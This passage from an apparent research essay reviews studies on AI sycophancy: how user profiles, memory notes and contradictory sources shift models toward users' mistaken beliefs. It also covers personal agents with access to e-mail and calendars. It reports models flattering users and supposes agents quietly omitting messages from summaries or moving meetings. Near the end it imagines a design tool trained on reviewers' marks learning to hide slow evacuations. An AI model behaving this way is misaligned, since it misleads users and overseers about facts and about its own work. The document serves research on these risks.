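Knowledge of the person may not be the cause. The full conversations contain everything in the profile and more, but raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise, which came with the profile, had more effect than the information. Google DeepMind's five-day trial had a similar problem. Padding the context with unrelated conversations that described no user still raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for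 Llama. Models that understood a student's personality better did not agree with that student more.

By contrast, when two of the models explained government policies, access to a student's conversations made no clear difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it had failed to infer them. Apparently, a model can flatter users without information about them, but needs to have inferred a user's politics to slant an explanation to suit them.

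Commercial memory systems usually store brief notes instead of whole conversations. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues tested three of these systems in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), using simulated users who held a mistaken belief. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly by itself, it switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

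The model did worse with less information about the user. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per moral conversation, and it tended to record the user's mistaken belief but drop the assistant's objection to it. Sycophancy with Mem0 barely changed when the assistant argued back, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Correct notes moved models from a wrong moral answer to the right one in 72% to 87% of cases.

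This looks more like trust in whatever the notes contain than a strategy for pleasing a particular person. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes the same argument about sycophancy in general. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contradictory claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often followed the source. If this argument is right, developers who suppress sycophancy may also make models worse at using new information.

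In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with stored facts about a user and found a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy. They built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then keeping those that also made other models fail. The figure therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

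### Agents with access to a user's accounts

In the autumn of 2026, companies began to give models much more information to store. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send e-mail and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them in September on more expensive plans. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Meta's chief executive said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

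An agent like this can know far more about its user than the nine facts in a persuasion trial, because an inbox may contain years of arguments, purchases and medical appointments. It also has more ways to influence the user. To make someone miss a meeting, a chatbot would have to talk them out of going, whereas an agent with access to the calendar could move the meeting. Moving it would be interference more than manipulation, but the agent could also choose which messages to mention in its morning summary, and few users would check what it had left out.

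Other people are exposed as well. If a contractor connects his e-mail to an agent, the agent can read everything the transit system's chief engineer has written to him and then draft a message to her. She never agreed to this, and wiping the memory of the city's own design system would not protect her.

Whether anyone has an incentive to use these agents that way is a separate question. The sycophancy tests suggest a more ordinary risk, that an agent records a user's mistake and acts on it for months. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents know when to ignore, limit or update a memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) argues that developers should treat memory as part of safe deployment and should test filters on what an agent may store.

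Researchers could learn a lot by randomly assigning people agents that all send new messages but differ in whether they can also read old ones. If both kinds influenced their users equally, the ability to send messages would matter more than the extra knowledge gained from reading old ones.

### Differences other than knowledge

Comparing these systems, from AlphaFold to Muse, does not show that influence grows with knowledge of individuals, because AlphaFold and a personal agent differ in many other ways. The agent has learned from human writing, talks to its user all day, belongs to a company that wants people to keep using it, and can act in the world. Any of these could explain a difference in behaviour.

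Experiments that change one thing inside a single system avoid much of this problem, so swapping the advertisements is more informative than comparing Facebook with a Go program. But like the persuasion trials, these experiments can show only what models of particular people add to general knowledge.

The evidence lacks a useful case, a system like the transit planner that has a vocabulary full of human needs and no other information about people, but is scored on reviewers' approval. A company with such a design tool could give two copies the same specification and train one on a simulator's score and the other on reviewers' marks. If only the copy trained on marks began to hide slow evacuations, the specification's wording could not be the whole explanation. If neither did, it would still matter how good the reviewers were at spotting slow evacuations.
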